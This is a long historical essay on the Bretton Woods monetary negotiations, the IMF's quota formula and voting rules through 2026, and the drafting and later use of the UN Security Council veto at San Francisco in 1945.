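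In July 1944, less than a month after the Normandy landings, delegations from 44 countries met at a hotel in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to agree on new rules for money. More than 700 delegates attended for three weeks, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024). That was too little time to settle the substance, but American and British officials had largely fixed the outcome beforehand, according to *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994), Mikesell's memoir of his years as a young economist at the US Treasury, which describes the conference as a drafting meeting. The planning had taken two and a half years and was nearly finished before the war ended, whereas the 1919 Paris conference had opened without an agreed agenda.

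### Two plans

John Maynard Keynes, the critic of the Versailles treaty, led the British side. The British government had asked him to answer German propaganda about a "New Order" in postwar finance, and by September 1941 his plan was circulating in the British Treasury. Harry Dexter White, an economist at the US Treasury, wrote his first outline that December, shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and neither man had seen the other's work.

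Both men wanted steady exchange rates and an end to discriminatory currency controls. They also saw that a country importing more than it exports needs foreign money to cover the gap. If nobody lends it any, it will probably devalue or shut out imports. They disagreed about how much to lend and who should bear the risk.

Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, in effect a bank for central banks, with its own unit of account called bancor. A country that ran a deficit would overdraw its account at the union, up to a limit that depended on its quota, and the countries it had bought from would receive matching credits. Since every overdraft would create an equal credit, the union could lend without first collecting any money.

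White's stabilization fund would hold gold and national currencies that members had paid in. A country in deficit would use its own currency to buy the foreign currency it needed from the fund. The fund could therefore lend only what it held, which White first put at $5 billion or more.

### One surplus under both plans

Suppose that after the war the United States sells the rest of the world $6 billion more than it buys, and the buyers have no spare gold or dollars. Assume an American quota of $8 billion in Keynes's union and $2.9 billion in White's fund, both figures that US officials used in 1943.

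In the clearing union, the buyers overdraw their accounts and the United States gets a credit of $6 billion in bancor. Keynes's published plan charged members 1 per cent a year on the part of any credit or overdraft above a quarter of their quota, and another 1 per cent on the part above half. For the United States the thresholds are $2 billion and $4 billion, so it pays 1 per cent of $4 billion plus 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $60 million a year. The union's board also discusses with Washington whether to raise the value of the dollar or cut import barriers. It cannot order either, though it can require a heavy borrower to devalue.

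In White's fund, the buyers use pounds and francs to purchase the dollars that the United States has paid in. These dollars run out with more than half of the surplus still unpaid, although the fund can get some more by spending other members' gold. The fund may then declare the dollar scarce and ration it, which lets members restrict their purchases from America. White insisted this would never be necessary but did not explain why. The United States pays no charge on its surplus. Other countries have to find the remaining $3 billion or so elsewhere or go without the goods.

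American officials objected to the size of the credit, not to the $60 million penalty, which was small. Keynes suggested quotas of three-quarters of each country's average pre-war trade. World exports and imports together had averaged about $50 billion in 1937 and 1938, so quotas would total about $38 billion. If every other member used its whole overdraft and the United States was the only creditor, it would hold $30 billion in bancor. One of Mikesell's colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, Iceland would have had to stand ready to lend almost 300 times its annual output of $100 million.

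Critics of this calculation fairly pointed out that Canada and Latin America would have surpluses too, that Washington could curb its own exports, and that the board would restrain heavy borrowers, but none of this capped the American commitment. The negotiators looked for a cap but found that as a large creditor approached its limit, other members would start to doubt whether bancor could still buy that creditor's goods.

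Some of White's colleagues thought Keynes's plan was technically better. It lost because Congress would not have accepted it, and no scheme could work without American goods and money. Britain was also in a weak position to argue, because it needed a large American loan for the years after the war and had already promised to give up trade discrimination in return for wartime supplies. By September 1943 the British had dropped Keynes's clearing union and were trying to improve White's plan.

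Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury originally wanted any change in a member's exchange rate to require three-quarters of the votes. The United States expected to hold more than a quarter, so it could have blocked any change in another country's rate. The foreign delegations refused and White gave way. The American and British governments published their compromise as a Joint Statement in April 1944, and at Bretton Woods they and the Canadians rejected most motions that contradicted it.

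### Pegs and quotas

The conference created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Each member of the Fund would declare a par value for its currency in gold or dollars and keep the market rate close to it. The United States fixed the dollar at $35 an ounce of gold. A member could change its par value to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" in its foreign payments. The delegates left that phrase undefined. The member needed the Fund's consent once its changes added up to more than 10 per cent. Economists call such rates pegged but adjustable.

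A member's quota determined what it paid in, what it could borrow and how many votes it had. A country with a quota of $100 million normally paid $25 million in gold and $75 million in its own currency. It could then buy up to $25 million of foreign currency a year until the Fund held $200 million of the country's currency, which allowed purchases of $125 million in all. Mikesell thought it illogical to use one number for all three purposes, since the countries that most need to borrow are seldom the ones best able to contribute.

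### A formula made to order

In April 1943 White asked Mikesell for a quota formula based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. He did not specify the weights, but the formula had to give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. President Roosevelt had agreed to this ranking of the four main Allies, and White said he did not care where France ranked.

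Mikesell spent four days at a calculator and went through dozens of combinations before he settled on

Q = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

where Q is the quota, Y national income, R gold and dollar holdings, M average imports, V the largest variation in exports, and X average exports.

National income affected the result most and was the least reliable figure. Only the United States and Britain had official estimates. Mikesell estimated the others from wage rates, family spending and tax data, and admits to taking "a certain amount of freedom" to reach the quotas White wanted. He put Soviet income at $32 billion, and two per cent of that, $640 million, made up most of the $763 million that the formula gave the Soviet Union.

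France was the main problem. By the formula it should have had about twice China's quota. To push it below China, Mikesell would have had to put its national income at less than half of Britain's, when the evidence pointed to at least two-thirds. The Treasury's first memorandum, in June 1943, listed eleven countries and left France out. Later lists changed the numbers instead.

| Quota, $ million | Mikesell's formula, 1943 | Treasury list, January 1944 | Quota committee's report, July 1944 |
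|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 763 | 900 | 1,200 |
| China | 350 | 600 | 550 |
| France | 700 to 800 | 500 | 450 |
| India and Burma | just over 350 | 300 | 400 |

At Bretton Woods, White told Mikesell to keep the quota formula secret. When delegates on the quota committee demanded to know where their figures came from, Mikesell gave a rambling twenty-minute talk that made the process sound as scientific as possible. The Canadian delegate, who had agreed his position with the Americans beforehand, then moved to accept the list of quotas. Pierre Mendès-France, the head of the French delegation, cornered Mikesell in the hotel and became furious when Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau explained that Roosevelt had promised China the fourth-largest quota.

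The Soviet Union, whose quota the Treasury had raised twice, signed the agreement but never joined the Fund. The variables in the quota formula largely remained in use. The version that the IMF (2016) describes weights national output at 50 per cent, openness to the world economy at 30 per cent, economic variability at 15 per cent and reserves at 5 per cent.

### How much the poorer countries mattered

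Mikesell writes that the committees at Bretton Woods "presented a facade of democratic procedure". In *Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* (2014), the political scientist Eric Helleiner disputes the usual picture of Bretton Woods as an Anglo-American deal. He argues that American plans grew partly out of earlier financial cooperation with Latin America, and that officials from Latin America, China and India pressed for a settlement that would support economic development. Nineteen of the 44 delegations were Latin American, and Helleiner says they helped make development a purpose of the World Bank alongside postwar reconstruction.

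Mikesell's memoir supports part of this. White and his staff had worked on a proposal for an Inter-American Bank in 1940, and White's early drafts proposed bodies to finance raw materials and stabilise commodity prices. Other American officials objected to these bodies, which disappeared from the plans before the conference. The Latin American delegations did win smaller subscriptions to the World Bank.

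Poorer countries had less success with the Fund. *Authors Debate Impact of Bretton Woods on IMF, Past and Future* recounts how Kurt Schuler found transcripts of the conference in the US Treasury's library. According to a Cato Institute article on the transcripts, poorer countries asked for larger quotas and smaller gold payments, and Egypt asked for regional seats on the board. The conference debated these proposals and voted them down. Helleiner is therefore most convincing on the origins of the plans and on the Bank. Mikesell's account of who would control the Fund still looks right, even allowing for a Treasury official's tendency to overstate the Treasury's influence.

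### The end of the pegs

The pegs lasted about a quarter of a century, but for half of that time the system did not work as its designers intended. Paul Solman, writing for the American broadcaster PBS, credits the conference with settling currency tensions for the whole period. The main European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958. Until then, an exporter who earned pounds or francs could not freely exchange them for dollars, because European governments had too few. From 1950 a European Payments Union cleared debts within Europe, much as Keynes had wanted to do for the world. The Fund stayed out of it under pressure from the US Treasury, and Mikesell considers the Fund "largely irrelevant" for its first fifteen years. The money for recovery came largely from elsewhere, including the Marshall Plan.

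The full system then ran for less than thirteen years. Its weak point was the dollar. Other countries had pegged their currencies to it, so the United States could not devalue against all of them without changing the official price of gold, which required an act of Congress. In 1944 hardly anyone thought the United States would need to devalue. By the late 1960s it had large balance-of-payments deficits, and in August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. Governments agreed on new pegs that December, but by March 1973 the major currencies were floating.

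The United States, the creditor in 1944, had since become a debtor with an interest in the rules it once rejected. According to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the IMF in October 2026 to do more about global imbalances, including the exchange rates and "non-market policies" that drive them. This is close to the pressure on surplus countries that Keynes wanted.

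The Fund outlived the exchange rates it was supposed to protect by becoming a lender to countries in financial trouble, mostly developing countries. Mikesell argues that the Fund and the Bank survived because they "had too much money to fail". Governments could also enlarge the Fund cheaply, because a member that pays in more gets a larger reserve claim in return and need not count the payment as spending.

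### The trade organisation that never opened

White's first draft gave the Fund powers over tariffs and export subsidies. He dropped them, partly because the State Department was planning a separate trade body. Negotiations on that body lasted until March 1948, when more than fifty governments signed a charter in Havana for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which was to deal with tariffs, employment, commodity agreements, cartels and foreign investment. American protectionists disliked the charter, and so did many business groups that favoured freer trade but thought it had too many exceptions. In December 1950 the Truman administration gave up asking Congress to approve it. Other governments had been waiting for the United States and abandoned the project.

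The Bretton Woods agreements had also met strong opposition in the United States. Leading New York bankers condemned the Fund, and Senator Robert Taft compared lending through it to "pouring money down a rat hole". Keynes told the House of Lords that the Fund was the exact opposite of the gold standard, while White told Congress that the two were compatible, and Taft quoted Keynes against White. But Congress approved the agreements in July 1945, while the country was still at war with Japan. The administration had also submitted them as an ordinary bill, which needed only a majority in each house, and not as a treaty, which would have needed the two-thirds Senate vote that Wilson failed to win. Mikesell suspects that the Fund and Bank might never have existed if the plans had been less advanced when the war ended. The ITO's failure supports him, although its charter would also have committed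 members to a good deal more.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), intended as a stopgap, took the ITO's place. Twenty-three governments had signed it in October 1947 so that they could start cutting tariffs before the ITO opened. They applied it "provisionally" from January 1948, and each could keep existing laws that conflicted with parts of it. Truman could join without a new vote because Congress had already authorised him to negotiate tariff cuts. The provisional agreement governed most trade among its members until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, and its text remains part of the WTO's rules.

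### Votes and the American veto

The Fund's voting system has changed far less than its purpose. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one for each 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, gives Ethiopia's quota as 300.7 million SDRs. That provides 3,007 votes, and basic votes bring the total to 4,459, or 0.09 per cent of all votes. In April 2017, the United States had 16.53 per cent, Japan 6.16 and China 6.09, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) still puts the American share at roughly 16 per cent, and the Brazilian report *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) still places Japan slightly ahead of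 China.

Three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, must agree to any amendment of the Fund's articles. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes, so it can block an amendment by itself. In 1944 its quota was about 31 per cent of the planned total and the threshold was 80 per cent. When members rewrote the articles in the 1970s, the American share was shrinking towards a fifth, and they raised the threshold to 85 per cent. The higher threshold has let the United States keep its veto even though its relative weight has fallen by nearly half since 1944.

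The veto held up a reform that the Fund's governors had agreed in December 2010 to give more weight to countries such as China, Brazil and Mexico. In March 2014 the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explained that the reform still lacked the American approval it needed. Congress approved the reform in December 2015. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017), and it took effect five days later.

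The next quota increase has also been delayed. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 per cent rise in every quota, taking the total from about 476 billion SDRs to about 715 billion. The rise does not change relative shares, so the United States keeps its veto, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Even so, only 109 members with 70.22 per cent of quotas had consented by the end of April 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* (2025). By that October the number was 132, according to a second IMF paper with the same title. The Fund has moved the deadline several times, most recently to 15 November 2026, and in mid-October Bessent was still seeking approval from Congress.

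Votes can't be redistributed until after the increase, and the governments disagree about how to do it. Bessent wants a new formula that reflects each member's place in the world economy, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection for small members. A new formula could raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026).

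An unwritten part of the settlement has been just as durable. In 1946 the US government decided to nominate an American to run the Bank and a European to run the Fund, and every head of either institution since has fitted that pattern. In April 2026 the Fund's members agreed on reform principles calling for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent" choice of its managing director (Ekeghe, 2026, *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process*). The wording does not oblige European governments to give up the post.

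## San Francisco, 1945: the United Nations Charter and the veto

The Allies negotiated the rules on war and peace separately from the Bretton Woods agreements on money. They finished them in San Francisco, where delegates from fifty countries wrote the Charter of the United Nations (UN) between 25 April and 26 June 1945. The Charter came into force on 24 October. It gives every member one vote in a General Assembly, which can mostly only make recommendations. A much smaller Security Council can give orders that all members must obey, including orders to cut off trade or use force.

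The Charter's preamble affirms the equal rights of "nations large and small". Five countries nevertheless hold permanent seats on the Security Council, and each can block almost any important decision there. Each can also block any amendment to the Charter, including one that would take away its veto.

### Planning before the war ended

Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning a new world organisation in 1939. The work became serious in early 1942, when a special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and President Roosevelt had a preliminary draft by March 1943. This chronology comes from *Research note on the UN Charter*, a case study for Forethought by van der Merwe and Hadshar, which is based on 20 hours of research and which experts did not review. They trace the American proposals partly to a private group, the Commission to Study the Organization of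 Peace. Its founder, the historian James Shotwell, had belonged to the Inquiry, Wilson's team of experts for the 1919 conference.

Chance helped settle how centralised the United Nations would be. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, wanted to give much of its authority to regional blocs, while his superior, Cordell Hull, wanted a single central organisation. Welles had to resign in August 1943 because reports of a sexual scandal were about to appear, and Pasvolsky's later drafts followed Hull's view (James 2024, *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*).

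The UN's planners wanted an agreement while the fighting continued because they feared that in peacetime governments would lose interest in world affairs and turn to rebuilding their own cities. They were probably right to hurry. Germany surrendered on 8 May, two weeks into the conference, and the British, French, Soviet and Chinese foreign ministers all left early.

The planners could also study the League's failures. Any member of the League Council could block most decisions, and the Council could only recommend military action. The Charter took this blocking power from most members and let the new Security Council order sanctions and call on forces that members promised to make available. The planners dropped the guarantee in Article 10 of the Covenant, which had done much to turn the US Senate against the League. UN members promise not to use force against one another's territory, but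 they do not promise to defend it. The planners also wanted every great power to join. The United States had stayed out of the League, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. Stalin still resented the expulsion when he argued for a broad veto.

Roosevelt courted Congress more carefully than Wilson had. Both houses passed resolutions in 1943 supporting an international organisation, and he put senior Republicans, including Senator Arthur Vandenberg, in the delegation to San Francisco. The State Department ran its first big publicity campaign and sent the draft proposals to more than 1.25 million people. In December 1944 only 43 per cent of Americans had heard of the plan, but by April 1945, 94 per cent knew about the conference. The Charter was also separate from the peace treaties, so objections to the terms for Germany gave senators no reason to reject it. The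 Senate approved it in July by 89 votes to 2.

### Dumbarton Oaks and the Yalta formula

Between August and October 1944, officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China worked out a draft at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to be seen negotiating with China, Japan's enemy, so the Americans and British met first with the Soviets and then with the Chinese. The published proposals contained most of the later Charter but left out the Security Council's voting rules.

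James shows that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto, contrary to the common claim that Stalin forced it on reluctant Western governments. They disagreed about whether a great power should vote on a dispute to which it was a party. An American memorandum of December 1943 would have made any such party abstain. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, rejected this at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, and Stalin rejected it again in a letter to Roosevelt that December. The Soviet Union expected most Council members to be friendly to the United States, so it had more to lose from abstaining.

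In January 1945 Roosevelt told Pasvolsky he worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might come before the Council and the United States would have no vote. The journalist James Reston later wrote that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed a weaker veto, and that no group of nations could withstand such a coalition.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the compromise at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member of the Security Council that was party to a dispute would abstain when the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but could veto sanctions or the use of force.

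It was more certain that there would be a veto than how many states would hold one. Britain wanted a permanent seat for France as a counterweight in Europe and a second colonial power, and the United States wanted one for China. Roosevelt also considered Brazil, while Stalin would have preferred just two permanent members. France at first signalled that it would decline the seat. It accepted after the United States persuaded it, and partly because a veto could, as one of its diplomats cabled home, keep the Council from "meddling unduly in affairs which are our own".

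Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that some kind of veto was close to inevitable but that France's was highly contingent. This seems right, and James's evidence supports it, although his title includes the word "evitable". But they are mistaken in one of their reasons, that Congress had rejected the League because it gave the United States no veto. Every member of the League Council had one.

### Five articles

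Article 23 names China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States as permanent members of the Security Council. Under the 1945 text the General Assembly elected six more members for two-year terms, and since 1965 it has elected ten. In choosing them, the Assembly is supposed to consider their contribution to peace and a fair geographical spread.

Article 27 sets out the Security Council's voting rule. Procedural decisions originally needed any seven of the eleven votes. All other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gave each permanent member a veto, though the article does not use that word. A party to a dispute had to abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement.

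Suppose the Soviet Union had a dispute with Iran in 1946. Any seven members of the Security Council could put it on the agenda, because that was a procedural decision. If the Council then wanted to recommend terms of settlement, the Soviet Union would have to abstain, but the other four permanent members could each veto the recommendation. If the dispute became a war and the Council wanted to impose sanctions, the Soviet Union could veto them. It could also veto recommended terms for a dispute between two other countries, because only parties to a dispute had to abstain.

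The elected members can also block a resolution, but only if enough of them withhold their votes. When the Council had eleven seats and a threshold of seven votes, the five permanent members needed at least two elected members to vote with them. Now that it has fifteen seats and a threshold of nine, they need at least four.

Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence against an armed attack until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A state using this right must report its actions to the Council but need not wait for permission. The article therefore matters most when a veto has stopped the Council from acting, and military alliances have relied on it ever since.

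Articles 108 and 109 govern amendments to the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could call a general conference to review the whole Charter, so no permanent member could veto the meeting. But any change the conference recommended would need the same ratifications as other amendments.

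Under these rules, any permanent member can block an amendment abolishing the veto. With today's 193 members, an amendment needs 129 ratifications, but if France alone refused to ratify and the other 192 members did, all five permanent members would keep their vetoes. A review conference could not get around this, because its proposals would go through the same ratification procedure. Amending Article 108 first would not work either, because that amendment would also need French ratification.

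### The smaller states' campaign

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and his successor, Harry Truman, kept the conference on schedule. On the day the conference opened, Truman received a full briefing on the atomic bomb, which most delegates knew nothing about.

The smaller states treated the Dumbarton Oaks text as a draft and proposed hundreds of amendments. Their best-known advocate was Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister and a former High Court judge, who got himself elected to twenty committees and subcommittees besides his main one. He courted reporters while the American and British delegations avoided them. According to Dee, in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, Evatt accepted that the great powers must have a veto over economic and military sanctions, since they would have to carry them out. He objected to a veto over discussion, which he described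 to the press as "a veto on a talking match."

On 22 May the smaller states submitted 23 questions about how the veto would work. One asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural. The answers took more than two weeks because the great powers disagreed. On 1 June the Soviet delegation declared that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, which the Americans would not accept. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June. Stalin called it insignificant and gave way.

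The four sponsoring governments then declared in a joint statement that if members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, that decision would itself be subject to the veto. A permanent member could thus use one veto to classify a question as substantive and a second to defeat it.

The Americans now felt able to push the rest through. At a delegation meeting on 8 June, Senator Tom Connally said he would tell the small powers that the United States considered the wording "essential if it was to join the Organization", according to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945). In committee he told delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up a copy and threw the pieces on the table.

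Australia's amendment would have removed the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. It lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable sent minutes later, Evatt listed New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba among his supporters. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had said they supported his general position. He took the result as evidence that most of the conference agreed with him. He was partly trying to present a defeat favourably, but fewer than half of the delegations present had voted against him.

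The committee later approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and again 15 abstentions. Under the conference's rules, both the sponsors' text and any amendments needed two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 15 abstainers had voted no, the veto would have failed 30 to 17, two votes short of two-thirds. The smaller states therefore had the formal power to stop the veto, but they did not use it because they believed Connally's threat, and a United Nations without the United States or the Soviet Union would have repeated the League's history. At the Assembly the next year, several Latin American delegates resented the accusation that they had abstained under pressure.

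### The review conference that never met

Evatt fought nearly as hard over the amendment rule. He regarded the Charter as a document for the transition from war to peace and thought later governments would need to revise it. He proposed that an amendment pass if two successive Assemblies approved it by a two-thirds vote and three of the five permanent members agreed. The Soviet Union wanted a permanent text. The American delegation had some sympathy for Evatt but would not let other countries rewrite a treaty after Congress had approved it.

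The Americans made smaller concessions. They accepted a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, instead of three-quarters, for calling a conference to review the Charter, and did not much mind setting a date for one. Under the final Article 109, if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could approve it.

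The US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that some smaller states also wanted a right to leave, because a single permanent member could veto amendments. Vandenberg opposed any clause that linked leaving to an unwelcome amendment, because only other countries could ever use it. The United States could veto any amendment it disliked. The final Charter had no withdrawal clause, and the committee instead put a statement on withdrawal in its records.

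Truman told the closing session that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". In 1946 Cuba asked the Assembly to call a conference to eliminate the veto. Gromyko declared that the Soviet Union categorically opposed any amendment of the Charter, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations. At its tenth session, in 1955, the Assembly agreed in principle to hold a review conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the date, but the committee never chose one. The smaller states had won only a guaranteed discussion of whether to hold a conference, which was worth much less than the conference itself, and even that might have achieved little without the power to change the text.

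### Who wrote the Charter

Hull wrote in his memoirs that the Dumbarton Oaks conference had adopted all the essential points of the American draft, and American accounts often describe the Charter as basically a US text. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that the historian Andrew Ehrhardt takes a different view. His research on the Foreign Office suggests that British officials let the Americans take the credit to help the plan through Congress. Gladwyn Jebb and the historian Charles Webster had led several years of British planning.

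The British government's *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations* states that the conference worked from the Dumbarton Oaks proposals and the Yalta formula. But other governments and some private groups changed the plan before the delegates signed the Charter.

| Who pressed for the change | What they obtained |
|---|---|
| Britain | A permanent seat for France; the final wording of Article 51; a trusteeship system that left British and French colonies outside unless their owners offered them |
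| Soviet Union | A vote for permanent members on sanctions against themselves; separate seats in the Assembly for Ukraine and Byelorussia |
| Latin American states | Room for regional defence when the Council fails to act; an invitation for Argentina, which had declared war on the Axis only in March 1945 |
| Australia and other smaller states | The Assembly's right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter; a pledge to act on employment and social progress; regular reports from colonial powers on their dependent territories |
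| American civic groups | References to education; a commission on human rights; a formal role for non-governmental organisations |

More than one country contributed to several of these changes. Australia's Department of External Affairs told its diplomats in May that a formula on regional defence included the main features of Australia's proposals. Dee thinks Evatt exaggerated his part, because the British had supplied the wording and the Latin Americans had been the angriest about the original text. The Soviet delegation brokered the compromise on employment between Australia and the United States.

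Evatt had more success on the General Assembly's powers than on the veto. The great powers wanted to confine the Assembly to general principles, while Evatt wanted it to discuss anything that affected international relations. He broke the deadlock by offering to limit the Assembly to matters within the scope of the Charter, which already kept the UN out of countries' domestic affairs. He then gave the Soviet delegation three versions and demanded that it accept one. Dee counts 26 of Australia's 38 amendments as adopted in whole, adopted in principle, or made unnecessary by other changes. This total overstates Australia's influence, because other delegations were responsible for some of the changes in the last group.

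Americans designed the Charter's structure and wrote most of the first full draft, but they did not write nearly all of the final text. Three chapters on dependent territories were not in the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, and the San Francisco conference considerably expanded the clauses on economic and social questions. However, only governments whose support the Americans needed made important changes to the Security Council provisions, mostly before the other delegates arrived.

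Much of the world had no part in drafting the Charter, including the enemy states, the neutrals and the peoples of nearly all the British and French colonies. James calls South Africa's Jan Smuts, who had helped plan the League of Nations, the most prominent figure from sub-Saharan Africa at the conference.

### The veto in use

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946. Syria and Lebanon had asked for the withdrawal of British and French troops, and an American draft resolution expressed confidence that the parties would negotiate the withdrawal. Britain and France abstained, as Article 27 required of parties to the dispute. The draft contained no orders and proposed only what Evatt had called a talking match, but the Soviet delegate thought it too weak and vetoed it. Britain and France said they would follow the resolution anyway.

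By the usual counts, the Soviet Union and Russia have together cast more than 120 vetoes, the United States more than 80, Britain about 30, and France and China fewer than 25 each. Exact totals vary, partly because some lists include closed votes on candidates for secretary-general. After 1989, Britain and France went more than thirty years without casting a veto.

The Soviet Union used many of its early vetoes to keep out new members that it considered friendly to the West. The United States cast its first veto in 1970, because until then it could usually find enough votes to defeat a resolution without one. Since then, it has used many of its vetoes on resolutions critical of Israel. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that both superpowers were using the veto on matters other than war and peace within a couple of years of the Charter, but this is true only of the Soviet Union. A permanent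 member needs its veto most when it has few allies on the Council, as the Soviet negotiators had expected in 1944.

Counts of vetoes also leave out the resolutions that nobody proposes because a veto is certain. The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, whom James quotes, blames vetoes and the threat of them for much of the Council's failure to respond to mass atrocities. Her examples include Rwanda, Darfur, Syria and Myanmar. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. The rule that the Americans drafted in 1943 would have required it to abstain.

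Defenders of the veto reply that it keeps the great powers in the organisation. Connally told the Assembly in 1946 that a Council decision against the determined opposition of a permanent member would mean war. In a summary of the arguments for general readers, the American Historical Association noted that critics of the veto were thinking of the UN as a national government. A national government can enforce its decisions because nobody in the country has comparable force, but the Security Council has no such advantage over the United States or Russia. A vote to coerce either would therefore commit the other members to a major war or prove to be a bluff.

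The history of the League gives this argument some support. Japan, Germany and Italy all gave up permanent seats on its Council, and the League expelled the Soviet Union, another permanent member. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council has left the UN in more than eighty years. The veto helps explain this, because a government that can block any order against itself has little reason to leave. Nuclear weapons also gave the great powers reasons for caution, and every government finds the UN useful for other purposes.

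This is a good defence of the veto over sanctions and force, but a much weaker one of the veto over mediation, new members and amendments, which do not require anyone to fight. Stalin's readiness to give up the veto on discussion suggests that the Americans might have secured a narrower rule if they had wanted one badly enough. They mostly did not, and Vandenberg was delighted that the veto was "so conservative from a nationalist standpoint".

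The Charter is a rather limited example of what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. The United States agreed to consult, to pay and to let others block Council action, but kept a veto over any action against itself. The smaller states accepted much less protection against the great powers than Ikenberry's bargain would suggest, because the alternative was probably an alliance that left them out. Connally told them that the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it".

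### Changes without an amendment

Members have changed how the Charter works several times without amending its text. The earliest change was to the effect of abstention. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which most readers in 1945 would have taken to mean five votes in favour. In 1946, however, permanent members began to abstain on resolutions they disliked but did not want to block, and the Council treated those resolutions as valid. In 1971 the International Court of Justice called this practice generally accepted. The practice made the veto a little less obstructive, because a permanent member no longer had to choose between supporting a measure and blocking it.

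The Soviet boycott of the Security Council in 1950 raised the question of whether the Council could act without a permanent member. The boycott began in January because China's seat still belonged to Chiang Kai-shek's government, which had lost the civil war to the Communists and fled to Taiwan. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June, the Soviet delegate was not there to object as the Council condemned the attack and asked members to help repel it. McDougal and Gardner, in *The Veto and the Charter*, describe this as the first time a world organisation had launched collective action against aggression. The Soviet Union returned in August and resumed its vetoes, and no permanent member has tried a long boycott since.

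The United States then looked for a way around the Soviet veto. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, the General Assembly can meet at short notice when a veto has stopped the Council from acting, and can recommend collective measures, including force, but can't order them. In 1956 members used the procedure against Britain and France, two American allies that had attacked Egypt together with Israel and vetoed ceasefire resolutions in the Council. The Assembly created an emergency force to supervise their withdrawal.

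That force became the model for large peacekeeping missions, which the Charter does not mention. The founders had expected the Council to command powerful forces under a Military Staff Committee, but the great powers never agreed on what to contribute, and the committee was effectively defunct by 1948. Peacekeepers have mostly gone where the parties had accepted a ceasefire and agreed to their presence. They are much weaker than the army the founders imagined, but they do not require the great powers to fight together.

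The largest change came on 25 October 1971, when the Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative and to expel Chiang's delegates. Supporters treated the vote as a decision about which government represented an existing member, so on their reading China kept its seat and its veto, no new member joined, and Article 108 did not apply. The Assembly had in effect given a permanent seat to a different government without needing the consent of the other four permanent members. Russia took over the Soviet seat, also without an amendment, after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

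In 2022 the General Assembly decided to hold a public debate within ten working days of every veto, but a permanent member can still block resolutions. None of these changes has taken away any member's veto, and governments that disliked a change usually had no vote that could stop it.

### Attempts to enlarge the Council

Members have formally amended the Charter on three occasions. Because the first package changed three articles, many accounts count five amendments.

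| Adopted | In force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | Security Council grows from 11 members to 15 (Article 23); the votes needed for a decision rise from seven to nine (Article 27); Economic and Social Council grows from 18 members to 27 (Article 61) |
| 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | Calling a review conference takes nine Council votes instead of seven (Article 109) |
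| 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | Economic and Social Council grows to 54 (Article 61) |

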